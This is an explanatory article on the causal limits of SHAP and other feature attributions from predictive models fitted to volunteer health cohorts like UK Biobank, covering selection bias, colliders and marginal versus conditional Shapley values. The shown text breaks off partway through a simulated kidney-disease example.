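# Causal Limits of Feature Attributions from Cohorts with Selective Participation

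## Fitted models, feature attributions and volunteer cohorts

A feature attribution is a score for how much one input contributed to a predictive model's output, for one person or on average over many. Health researchers often compute these scores after fitting a model to data from a large volunteer study, and the results are easy to misread as a list of causes. Suppose a team fits a model that predicts a chronic disease from a few dozen features, and the attributions show predicted risk rising with age except among people who live alone, for whom it stays flat. Living alone may change how the disease develops. Or older people who lived alone and already had the disease may have tended not to join the study, in which case the flat line reflects who took part rather than how the disease develops with age. Both explanations could produce the same data, and so the same fitted model, with equally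 accurate predictions for the participants. Telling them apart requires outside information about how people entered the study and about the causal relationships between the variables.

### How people come to be in a cohort

A cohort is a group of people whom researchers recruit, measure and then follow for years to see who falls ill. UK Biobank, one of the best known, recruited between 2006 and 2010. Its organisers posted invitations to 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of 22 assessment centres, and 503,317 (5.45%) joined, according to *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017).

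The organisers found these people through National Health Service records. According to UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010), they used only name, address, sex, date of birth, NHS number and general practice, and had not seen anyone's medical records. Illness therefore did not directly affect who received a letter, but it could affect every later step. A recipient had to book an appointment, travel to it, spend two to three hours on questions and measurements, give blood, and sign a consent form that gave the study access to their health records for many years. Anyone who refused the blood sample or the record access could not join. Participants could later withdraw and ask UK Biobank to destroy their samples.

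Other cohorts recruit differently. Our Future Health, which aims to enrol five million UK adults, emails blood donors and posts letters to random addresses near its clinics until it has covered the whole area. Any adult resident can also sign up on its website without an invitation. Over 2.7 million people have consented, according to Our Future Health's *Programme design and recruitment*. Cook, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Profile*, estimate that 4.5% of the people and households the programme writes to eventually consent. The German National Cohort started from random samples of residents supplied by civil registration offices. Rach, Sand and colleagues (2025), in *The baseline examinations of the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, report that staff sent reminder letters to people who did not answer, phoned them up to five times and sent a final letter titled "Your last chance to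 participate". Inviting a random sample does not produce a random sample of participants, because people in all these studies choose whether to take part.

It helps to distinguish the participants, the people invited and the target population, which is the group a researcher chooses to draw conclusions about. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) uses everyone whom UK Biobank invited as its target population. A doctor who wants to apply a UK Biobank finding to British adults in general has a wider target. This adds a second gap, between the people invited and British adults, because UK Biobank invited only people in one age range who lived near its centres, which were mostly urban. For Our Future Health, the invited group is harder to define because people can also join through an open website.

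Participation is selective when the probability of enrolling depends on people's characteristics, their diagnoses or the causes of either. Fry and colleagues found that about 9% of invited people aged 60 or over took part in UK Biobank, compared with 3% of those aged 40 to 44. The rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. Van Alten and colleagues found that 4.4% of participants reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of people in the 2011 census who were eligible for an invitation.

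Volunteers are not healthier in every respect, though. *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants* (Straub, 2026) profiles the Our Future Health cohort. According to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science at Oxford, participants reported depression and anxiety more often than people in national surveys, but their lung cancer rates were below national figures at all ages.

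For the opening case, one relevant check is the share of people living alone, which was 18.5% in UK Biobank and 18.1% in the matched census sample. This comparison is too coarse to show that the participants are representative, because the shares could match even if, for example, the older people living alone who enrolled were unusually fit. Weighting is meant to correct such differences by counting each participant in proportion to one divided by their estimated probability of taking part, so that someone from a group that mostly stayed away counts for several people. It can correct only the differences that the estimated probabilities capture.

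### What a fitted model approximates

Write $Y$ for the outcome, equal to 1 for people with the disease and 0 for the rest, $X$ for the features, and $S=1$ for taking part. A model fitted to the cohort approximates

$$f(x)\approx \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\;S=1],$$

the average outcome among participants who have features $x$. Because $Y$ is 0 or 1, this average is the proportion of those participants who have the disease.

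The reason lies in how fitting works. Suppose the model predicts some number $c$ for everyone with features $x$, and the fitting procedure penalises squared error. The expected penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-c)^2\mid x,S=1]=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x,S=1)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,S=1]-c\bigr)^2.$$

Only the second part depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c$ equals the average. The logarithmic penalty that most disease classifiers use is also smallest at the average. Real models only come close to the average, because data are finite and each type of model can fit only certain patterns.

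The condition $S=1$ is easy to forget because it holds for every row of the data. More participants or a more flexible algorithm will bring $f$ closer to the average among participants, but not to $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ in the target population if the two averages differ.

Models express their output either as a probability $p$ or as log-odds, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of one half, negative below it and positive above it, with no upper or lower limit, which is convenient for a model that works by adding up contributions. Logistic regression and many tree-based models do their adding on this scale and convert to a probability at the end. The scale matters for what counts as an interaction, as some invented predictions for two features show:

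| Participant | Predicted probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither smokes nor has high blood pressure | 4% | −3.18 |
| Smokes only | 8% | −2.44 |
| High blood pressure only | 12% | −1.99 |
| Both | 24% | −1.15 |

In this model, smoking is associated with an extra 4 percentage points of risk among people with normal blood pressure and an extra 12 among people with high blood pressure. On the log-odds scale, the differences are 0.74 and 0.84. A statistical interaction is a departure from additivity on a stated scale, so the model has a large interaction in probabilities and a slight one in log-odds. Switching scales won't remove the pattern in the opening case, because a risk that is flat with age for one group and rises for another does so on both scales.

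### The Shapley value, worked by hand

Lloyd Shapley devised a formula in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning, the features take the place of the players and the prediction takes the place of the winnings. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee unified several existing attribution methods under this scheme in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and named the resulting scores SHAP values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies them as local feature attributions, which give each prediction its own score for every feature.

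For a model with a set $F$ of $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{A\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(A\cup\{j\})-v(A)\bigr].$$

Here $A$ runs over every group of features that leaves out $j$, and $v(A)$ is the average prediction when only the person's values for the features in $A$ are fixed. The term in square brackets is the change in this average when $j$ is added to $A$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $A$ come before $j$. With two features there are two orderings, so each fraction equals one half.

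Take the person in the last row of the table, who smokes and has high blood pressure, with a predicted risk of 24%. The calculation needs a background distribution, the set of people against whom to compare this person. Let it be the participants, and let them fall equally into the four rows. Then:

- With nothing known, the average prediction is (4 + 8 + 12 + 24) / 4 = 12%.
- With only smoking known, it is (8 + 24) / 2 = 16%.
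- With only high blood pressure known, it is (12 + 24) / 2 = 18%.
- With both known, it is 24%.

If smoking comes first, it raises the prediction by 4 points, from 12% to 16%, and high blood pressure then adds 8. If high blood pressure comes first, it adds 6 points, and smoking adds the remaining 6. Averaging over the two orders gives smoking (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 points and high blood pressure (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 points. These sum to 12, the difference between the average of 12% and this person's 24%. *The Explanation Game* (2019) uses this property to define additive feature attributions, whose scores sum to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, typically the average output.

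The calculation used only the model's predictions and the mix of participants. It did not account for why smokers have more disease or for the people who declined the invitation.

Some researchers avoid post-hoc attribution and instead fit a model whose workings they can read directly, such as a linear regression or an additive model that draws one curve per feature. Lundberg and Lee view an explanation of a prediction as a model in its own right, which they call an "explanation model". Here the term also covers models that are transparent by design. A regression coefficient and a SHAP value both describe a pattern in the sample, and a transparent model fitted to the cohort in the opening case would show the same flat line for people living alone. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) cites earlier findings that the weights of linear models and the curves of additive ones can make a feature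 look relevant when it has no association with the outcome.

### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Researchers draw it from knowledge of the subject, since data alone generally don't determine it.

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. For example, age increases both the need for reading glasses and the risk of heart disease, so glasses and heart disease are correlated although neither causes the other. A model without access to age would use glasses to predict heart disease, and glasses would have a positive attribution.

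A mediator lies on the causal path from a feature to the outcome. Suppose salt raises blood pressure, blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, and salt affects stroke risk in no other way. In a model that includes blood pressure, salt intake doesn't improve the predictions and may get an attribution near zero, even though eating less salt would prevent strokes.

Both examples depend on the difference between observing a value and setting it. If a stranger wears reading glasses, we can expect their risk of heart disease to be somewhat higher, but giving people reading glasses doesn't change their risk. Researchers in causal inference write the probability of $Y$ after observing $X=x$ as $P(Y\mid X=x)$, and the probability after setting $X$ to $x$ as $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$. Here $do$ means an intervention that fixes $X$ and so removes every arrow leading into $X$ in the causal graph.

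Martin and Haufe have an example in which the two can be put side by side in numbers. A patient ignores instructions and eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading $G$ depends on the carbohydrate eaten, $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y$, and on random noise $U$:

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U.$$

In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Under these assumptions, a patient with an observed glucose reading of 140 has about a 61% chance of having diabetes. If a doctor instead forced the reading to 140 with a sugar infusion, the chance would remain 15%, because glucose is an effect of diabetes in this example, not a cause.

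Glucose is also a collider in this diagram, which means that two other variables, breakfast and diabetes, both affect it. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated among patients in general but strongly related among patients with a reading of 140. At that reading, someone who ate 60 units of carbohydrate has a 93% chance of diabetes, while someone who ate 90 has an 11% chance, because the larger breakfast already accounts for the high reading.

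Looking only at people with a particular value of a collider has the same effect. Joseph Berkson described the classic medical case in 1946, in studies that use hospital patients to look for links between diseases. Suppose diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, are unrelated in a town of 100,000 people. The admission rates below are invented.

| Condition | People in the town | Share admitted | Hospital patients |
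|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Cholecystitis only | 1,800 | 50% | 900 |
| Diabetes only | 9,800 | 30% | 2,940 |
| Neither | 88,200 | 10% | 8,820 |

In the town, 2% of people have cholecystitis, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, 120 of 3,060 patients with diabetes have it (3.9%), compared with 900 of 9,720 patients without diabetes (9.3%). Diabetes looks protective there because a patient without it must have come in for some other reason, and an inflamed gallbladder is a fairly common one.

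The hospital finding holds as a prediction for hospital patients, though not for the town. It fails as a causal claim even for those patients, since giving one of them diabetes would not protect the gallbladder. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2023) stress in *Collider Stratification Bias I* that an estimate from a sample restricted to one value of a collider is not a valid causal effect even for the people in the sample.

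Enrolment in a cohort can select people much as hospital admission does, except that illness tends to keep them out. In the opening case, the disease might make a three-hour visit hard to manage, and someone living alone might have nobody to drive them there. Disease and living alone would then both affect participation, making it a collider, and restricting the data to participants conditions on it before anyone fits a model. Van Alten and colleagues found an association between age and poor health that changed direction in this way. In the census sample, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health. Among UK Biobank participants, they were about half a percentage point less likely to report it. A model fitted to those participants with birth cohort as its only feature would therefore give being older a small negative attribution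 for poor health.

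## What a feature attribution describes

A reader could take the negative attribution for being older, in the UK Biobank example, as support for three different claims about poor health:

- Reliance: the model predicts less poor health when the input changes from a later birth cohort to an earlier one.
- Association: among participants, older people report poor health slightly less often than younger people.
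- Effect: growing older makes a person less likely to be in poor health.

Here the claims about reliance and association are true, but the claim about effect is false. Checking reliance requires only the model, and involves changing an input and seeing whether the output changes. Checking association requires data, and an association among participants may not hold in the target population. In this case, it is reversed in the census. Checking an effect requires an experiment or assumptions about what causes what.

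A model can rely on a feature that has no association with the outcome on its own. Breakfast is such a feature in the blood glucose example, where a good model uses it to interpret the glucose reading. A weaker model may rely on such a feature because it has fitted noise. *Application of machine learning models on predicting the length of hospital stay*, a study of patients with fragility fractures, reports no significant correlation between any single feature and length of stay. Some features still ranked as important in its models, and the rankings differed greatly between models.

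Conversely, a feature can be associated with the outcome even though the model doesn't use it, because a correlated feature supplies the same information. Whether the unused feature gets a SHAP value of zero depends on how the software simulates removing features.

### Two ways to remove a feature

Most models can't run with some inputs left blank. To compute $v(A)$ in the Shapley formula, the software therefore fills in the features outside $A$ with values from the background distribution and averages the resulting predictions. It can draw those values in two ways:

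$$v_{\text{cond}}(A)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_A=x_A\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(A)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_A,X_{\bar A})\bigr].$$

Here $x_A$ stands for the person's own values and $\bar A$ for the features outside $A$. The conditional average takes the missing values only from people who share this person's known values, while the marginal average takes them from everyone in the background distribution.

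In the earlier smoking example, smoking and high blood pressure were independent among participants, so the two averages were the same. Suppose instead that half the participants smoke and half have high blood pressure, but 80% of smokers have high blood pressure. The model still predicts 8% for people who only smoke and 24% for people with both. If we know only that a person smokes, the conditional average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 24 = 20.8%. The marginal average is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 24 = 16%, because half of all participants have high blood pressure.

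The difference matters most for a feature that the model ignores. Take an invented linear model of diabetes risk that uses waist circumference and gives body mass index (BMI) a coefficient of zero:

$$f = 10 + 0.25\,(\text{waist}-90),$$

with risk in percent and waist in centimetres. Let waist average 90 with a standard deviation of 12, let BMI average 27 with a standard deviation of 4.5, and let the two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. The person to explain has a waist of 114 and a BMI of 36, each two standard deviations above average. People with a BMI of 36 have an average waist of 90 + 0.8 × 2 × 12 = 109.2, which gives these averages:

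| Known features | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Waist only | 16% | 16% |
| BMI only | 14.8% | 10% |
| Both | 16% | 16% |

In the conditional version, BMI adds 4.8 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes after waist, so its Shapley value is 2.4 points. Waist adds 6 points if it comes first and 1.2 if it comes after BMI, so its value is 3.6. In the marginal version, waist has a value of 6 points and BMI has a value of 0. In both versions, the values sum to 6 points, the difference between this person's prediction and the average prediction.

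*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the general marginal formula for a linear model, $\phi_j=\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, which multiplies the feature's coefficient by the difference between its value and its mean. A feature with a coefficient of zero therefore always gets an attribution of zero. The paper also compares marginal and conditional attributions for a linear model of five-year mortality, fitted to 25,535 people in NHANES, a US health survey. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. The marginal version gave BMI no importance, while the conditional version gave it some and gave the other features less.

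### Which version to use

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average but approximated it with the marginal one, which is much easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal average was itself the right definition. In their simplest example, two binary features always take the same value and the model outputs the first. When both equal 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and the conditional version attributes 0.25 to the feature the model uses and 0.25 to the one it ignores. They think this is a mistake because a non-zero attribution then doesn't imply that the model depends on the feature.

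They also ran simulations with linear functions and took $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$ as the correct answer. The marginal values came much closer to it. But for a linear model this formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the simulations show how far apart the two versions can be, but not which one researchers should want.

The main objection to the marginal version is that it tests the model on combinations of values that no real person has. When only the BMI of 36 is known, the software pairs it with every waist measurement in the background distribution, including very small ones. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the marginal version isolates the model's response to a feature, but warns that it often produces impossible combinations. These do no harm in the waist example because the model doesn't use BMI. But a flexible model that uses both features has had no such combinations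 to learn from, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that this is a real drawback when the question is which features carry information in the data as they occur.

Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the application, and they tested one case of each kind. In the first, they fitted a model of loan default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten of the top features, one by one, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking, because changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change the prediction. They call marginal attributions "true to the model".

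For the second case, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of those genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and so tends to keep only one or a few genes from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one because it gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. They call this being true to the data. An elastic net, a similar model that tends to keep correlated features together, did about as well with marginal values and took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

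In the simulated gene experiment, the genes influenced the response and never the reverse, no unmeasured variable influenced both, and the response did not affect which patients were in the data. In a volunteer cohort, any of these conditions may fail. Even when they all hold, the conditional version also gives credit to genes that merely correlate with one of the 40, so the experiment is not evidence that conditional values find causes.

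So marginal values suit questions about what the model relies on. Conditional values are closer to association, though they describe how a feature relates to the model's predictions, which may differ from how it relates to the outcome. Neither establishes a causal effect. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that the right method for scoring importance across a whole dataset depends on which association the researcher wants to learn about.

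Researchers still don't agree on whether the marginal or the conditional version should be the default. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for tree-based models, use the marginal version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend using the marginal version for tabular data and also discussing the conditional version where features are closely tied. They add that a Shapley value is underdetermined if its version isn't reported.

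### What "interventional SHAP" intervenes on

Many papers and software packages use the name "interventional" for the marginal version, which makes it sound like an estimate of what would happen if a doctor changed something about a patient. The name comes from the argument by Janzing and colleagues. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, but an analyst can type in a different number. The inputs cause the output in the ordinary sense that the program computes one from the other, and so

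$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y\mid do(X_A=x_A)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_A,X_{\bar A})],$$

where $\hat Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal average. The intervention takes place inside the computer, and Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that they are not discussing causal relations between features in the real world.

In the waist example, if an analyst lowers the waist entry from 114 to 90 and leaves BMI at 36, the predicted risk falls by 6 points. A person whose waist shrank that much would probably lose weight too, and their blood pressure and diet might also change, so their actual risk could fall by more or less than 6 points. If waist were only a marker of some other cause, the risk might not fall at all.

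The NHANES mortality model has a negative coefficient for systolic blood pressure, so entering a higher blood pressure lowers the predicted risk of death. The marginal SHAP values describe the model correctly, but using them as medical advice would be harmful, because trials have shown that treating high blood pressure prevents deaths.

Even specialists can blur this distinction. In their paper, Janzing and colleagues assume no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs determine the output. Sarpong and Commey overstate the paper's claim when they describe it as offering a causal interpretation if the user has specified the causal graph correctly. Other researchers do build Shapley values on a causal diagram of the features, which requires much stronger assumptions.

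### How recent cohort studies word their findings

Several recent cohort papers suggest an effect in the title or results but rule out a causal reading in the limitations section. Kambara, Chukka and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable machine learning for health disparities*, predicted type 2 diabetes in *All of Us*, a US volunteer cohort, and averaged the SHAP values within racial and ethnic groups. On average, income lowered the predicted risk of White participants by 1.2 percentage points and raised it by 2.6 points for Black participants and 2.3 points for Hispanic participants. White participants also had higher average incomes, and the paper concludes that income "may be protective against T2D". It suggests the same about education and high haemoglobin.

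These numbers show that the model relies on income, and that it predicts more diabetes for people with lower incomes. For haemoglobin, causation could easily run the other way, because long-standing diabetes can damage the kidneys and so cause anaemia. The limitations section says that SHAP values may capture correlations rather than causes, and that the volunteers don't match the US population. The attributions also come from only 44,056 of the 198,950 participants in the full cohort, because the model needed complete data. The model's average predicted risk for White participants was 29.9%, although only 20.7% of White participants in the full cohort had diabetes.

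In *Risk prediction for cardiovascular related diseases using PRS and EHR*, Kim, Song and Joo (2026) studied six diseases in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running US cohort. They describe HDL cholesterol as "a protective feature" for most of them and genetic predisposition as "a critical determinant" of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They note in their limitations section that SHAP values reflect model-dependent associations, not biological causes. The caution is warranted for HDL, since drugs that raise it have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks in large trials. Blood glucose was a dominant predictor of diabetes in the same study, but this is little evidence about causes, because doctors diagnose diabetes by measuring blood glucose, and Kim and colleagues took clinical measurements from the year of diagnosis where they could.

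The word "actionable" can also imply an effect. In *Explainable temporal machine learning of multimorbidity trajectories after acute myocardial infarction*, Onoja, Elomaa and colleagues (2026) grouped 12,701 UK Biobank participants by the illnesses that followed a heart attack, then predicted each person's group from earlier diagnoses and basic characteristics. Their subtitle refers to "mechanistic phenotypes", and they write in the discussion that the SHAP attributions "directly identify actionable" predictors. They acknowledge in the limitations section that the observational design precludes causal inference and that UK Biobank participants are unusually healthy. When they left out diagnoses from the week before the heart attack, the model's AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.635, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the accuracy therefore came from diagnoses that doctors recorded within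 days of the attack, which leaves little time to act on them.

A causal word in a paper's title may rest on evidence other than feature attributions. In *Chronic conditions and aortic disease risk*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report "predictive and etiological analyses" of 455,945 UK Biobank participants, and etiology means the study of causes. Besides fitting predictive models, they used Mendelian randomisation, a method for causal questions that treats inherited genetic variants as stand-ins for an exposure. They found some support for a causal role of high blood pressure. But they also write that the SHAP rankings and related results "suggest shared as well as divergent mechanistic pathways", which the rankings can't show on their own. They state in their limitations section that the observational analyses cannot establish causality.

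These four papers are examples, so they can't show how common the problem is. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, a 2026 article on exploratory analysis in medicine, says that people often read important features as causes of disease, and that authors may describe them that way without noticing. A more careful results sentence would name the model and the participants, as in "the model predicted higher risk for participants with lower incomes".

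Sarpong and Commey list three statements from published papers that they say no standard attribution method supports without strong additional assumptions:

- A feature caused the prediction. This is the most defensible of the three, because the inputs do cause the output in the sense that Janzing and colleagues use. It becomes misleading when readers take "the prediction" to mean the disease.
- Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution. This fails even in the waist example, where the marginal attribution is 6 points but an extra centimetre adds only 0.25.
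- One feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. This is a claim about the world, and a ranking of model inputs can't establish it.

One proposed reporting checklist has ten items and is presented as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. It includes the model and its training data, the background distribution, how researchers removed features, the uncertainty from sampling, and the known failure modes that apply, among other things. Readers of a paper that followed it could tell whether the values were conditional or marginal. The checklist is incomplete for cohort studies because it has no item on who declined to take part or what the target population is.

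### Uses that need no causal claim

Many uses of attributions need only information about reliance or association. A developer can check whether a model depends on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital's identification number. A bank can tell an applicant which entries lowered their score. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to check whether a model indirectly uses a sensitive feature that its developers left out, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could also do this. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses attributions to monitor models after deployment. A shift in their distribution can indicate that a model is treating new cases differently before anyone knows the outcomes.

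Attributions can also help researchers design a conventional clinical model. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, tried this on falls and related injuries among 245,614 people over 50 in south-east Scotland. They started with a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event, with 58 predictors and no interaction terms. They then fitted a more flexible model, a random survival forest, and used its SHAP values to suggest changes to the Cox model:

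- They dropped a feature if its average absolute attribution was negligible.
- They added a curved term if a feature's values had almost no linear correlation with its attributions.
- They split patients into groups, for example at age 65, and added an interaction term wherever another feature's attributions differed significantly between the groups.

This removed 22 features and added 221 interactions. The C-index on held-out patients rose from 0.805 to 0.815. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model assigns the higher risk to the one who falls first. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it supports using the procedure to improve predictions.

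The test can indicate an interaction where the model has none, so it doesn't show that all 221 pairs interact. Suppose stroke adds the same amount to predicted risk at every age but is more common among older patients. The attributions for stroke will then differ between the age groups, even though stroke and age don't interact in the model. Yan and colleagues found published support for all their recommendations, but that is weaker evidence than a direct test of each interaction.

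Yan and colleagues say that the attributions represent predictive associations and that any clinical intervention would need causal research first. Yet they write that predictors found in low-risk patients, such as anti-inflammatory painkillers, offer "new opportunities for early, targeted preventive interventions". That would be true only if the painkillers contribute to falls. The distinction between prediction and causation also matters for atrial fibrillation, which generally lowered the predicted risk of falling for patients under 65 and raised it for older ones. A prediction model can use this pattern if it recurs in new patients, but few doctors would conclude that the condition protects younger people from falls.

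The Scottish data came from routine health records, so nobody had to volunteer. In a volunteer cohort, the same procedure could pick up interactions that exist only because of who took part. Those interactions would still improve predictions for held-back participants, because they were selected in the same way as the participants used to fit the model.

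## Why attributions do not identify causes

The SHAP values for a feature can be identical whether the feature causes the outcome, results from it or shares a cause with it. The argument takes three steps:

1. Standard attribution software uses only the fitted model, the background distribution and the person's own values.
2. With enough data, the fitted model depends only on the joint distribution of features and outcome among the participants.
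3. Different causal diagrams can produce the same joint distribution.

A causal quantity is identified if researchers can show that it is computable from the available data under stated assumptions. Attributions alone can't identify a causal effect, because two causal diagrams that produce the same distribution also produce the same attributions, even when they imply different results from an intervention.

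Two variables are enough to see this. Here are invented figures for 1,000 people:

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Physically inactive | 200 | 300 |
| Physically active | 50 | 450 |

Suppose inactivity causes depression. Half the people are inactive for unrelated reasons, and 40% of them become depressed, compared with 10% of active people. Now suppose depression causes inactivity. A quarter of the people are depressed for unrelated reasons, and 80% of them are inactive, compared with 40% of everyone else. Both accounts give exactly the table above, and so could an account in which chronic pain causes both inactivity and depression.

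A model that predicts depression from activity might give inactive people a risk of 40% and active people a risk of 10%. The average is 25%, so inactivity gets an attribution of +15 percentage points. The attribution is the same whether inactivity causes depression or depression causes inactivity. Getting everyone to exercise would cut the rate of depression from 25% to 10% in the first case, but leave it at 25% in the second.

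Adding more features doesn't remove the problem. Bucur (2025) compares two causal diagrams, a chain in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$ and $X_2$ affects $Y$, and a fork in which $X_2$ affects both $X_1$ and $Y$. If the formula in the earlier waist and BMI example gives people's true risk, the example fits both diagrams, with BMI as $X_1$ and waist as $X_2$. In the chain, a higher BMI widens the waist, so raising someone's BMI from 27 to 36 would add 4.8 points to their expected risk. In the fork, a wider waist raises BMI, but a higher BMI doesn't widen the waist, so raising BMI by building muscle would add nothing to someone's risk. BMI has a conditional attribution of 2.4 points and a marginal attribution of 0 in both cases.

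*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) treats this as normal. It cites the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, a general result that observational data underdetermine the causal model behind them. Several models can fit the same data and still imply very different effects for the same intervention.

### Where the argument has exceptions

The argument applies to both standard versions of SHAP, but not to attribution methods that take a causal diagram as an extra input. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) points out that conditional SHAP values can pass credit backwards from effects to causes and can't remove confounding.

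Researchers also have useful causal information that isn't in the joint distribution. If a cohort recorded activity ten years before anyone became depressed, depression probably didn't cause the inactivity, although chronic pain could still have caused both. This information comes from the design of the study, and the attribution would be the same without it.

Different diagrams can produce the same distribution, but assuming a linear relationship with independent noise can sometimes rule out one direction of the arrow. Suppose $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $Y$ equals $X$ plus independent noise with the same distribution. When we predict $Y$ from $X$, the errors have the same spread at every value of $X$. When we predict $X$ from $Y$, the spread depends on $Y$, because $X$ is almost fully determined when $Y$ is close to 0 or 2 but could be anything from 0 to 1 when $Y$ is 1. Only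 the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ therefore fits the assumption. We can't determine the direction this way if the variables are normally distributed, because the errors then look the same in both directions, or if the data are a table of two yes-or-no variables, like the one for depression.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, tested how much this matters. They simulated data from 500 random causal models in each of several settings and compared the estimates of various methods with the true effects of intervening on each feature. LiNGAM is an algorithm that looks for the clue just described. The figures are correlations with the true effects, for models with five features:

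| Simulated data | LiNGAM | SHAP | Simple correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Linear, non-normal noise | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Hidden confounders | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Relationships drawn from random neural networks | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

LiNGAM is almost perfect when its assumptions hold and poor otherwise. SHAP does about equally well with normal and non-normal noise, so it does no better when causal direction can be inferred from the data. Its attributions have correlations with the true effects well above zero, which makes them a reasonable source of hypotheses. But ranking features by their simple correlation with the outcome did at least as well in all eight settings that Flaxman and colleagues tried, and with 13 features SHAP's correlation with the true effects fell to 0.34.

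Data can also narrow the possible causal diagrams without identifying the right one. In this case, *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* finds the set of diagrams that fit the data and reports a list of causal attributions across them. Reporting a list seems more honest than reporting a single number, though a long list may be hard to act on.

### Whether an accurate model must have found the mechanism

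A large model can predict a disease well without having learned how it works, contrary to many people's intuition. In the depression example, the best predictions a model of any size can make are 40% and 10%, whether activity affects depression or depression affects activity. Testing the model on held-back participants can't show which is true, since they come from the same distribution. Testing it on people whose activity someone had deliberately changed would help, but that would be an experiment, and the causal evidence would come from the experiment.

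A model's accuracy is little evidence that its coefficients measure causal effects. *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, an example in the scikit-learn documentation, simulates hourly wages for 10,000 people from their experience, a parent's wage, their ability and whether they have a college degree, which adds 2 to the wage. A linear regression on all four features recovers the true coefficients and explains 97.5% of the variance in wages. Without ability, the regression still explains 96.8%, but the coefficient for the degree rises to about 3 because able people are more likely to have one. Someone with only the second model could not tell from its fit that a feature was missing.

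Very high accuracy can be a sign that a model relies on consequences of the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues took data from a randomised trial of marketing emails, where the outcome was whether a customer visited the website, and added a column equal to the outcome plus noise. A classifier reached an AUC of 0.998 entirely because of that column, and SHAP ranked it as the most important feature. Their own method, trained specifically to estimate causal effects, also gave the column a large effect. In medical data, the consequences of a disease, such as symptoms, test results and prescriptions, often predict it better than its causes do.

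### A simulated hospital model

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a simulation in which several of these problems occur at once. The outcome is kidney disease, and every arrow in their diagram is a positive effect:

- Smoking raises the risk of hypertension, which raises the risk of kidney disease.
- Diabetes raises the risk of kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin.
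- Age raises the risk of kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely.

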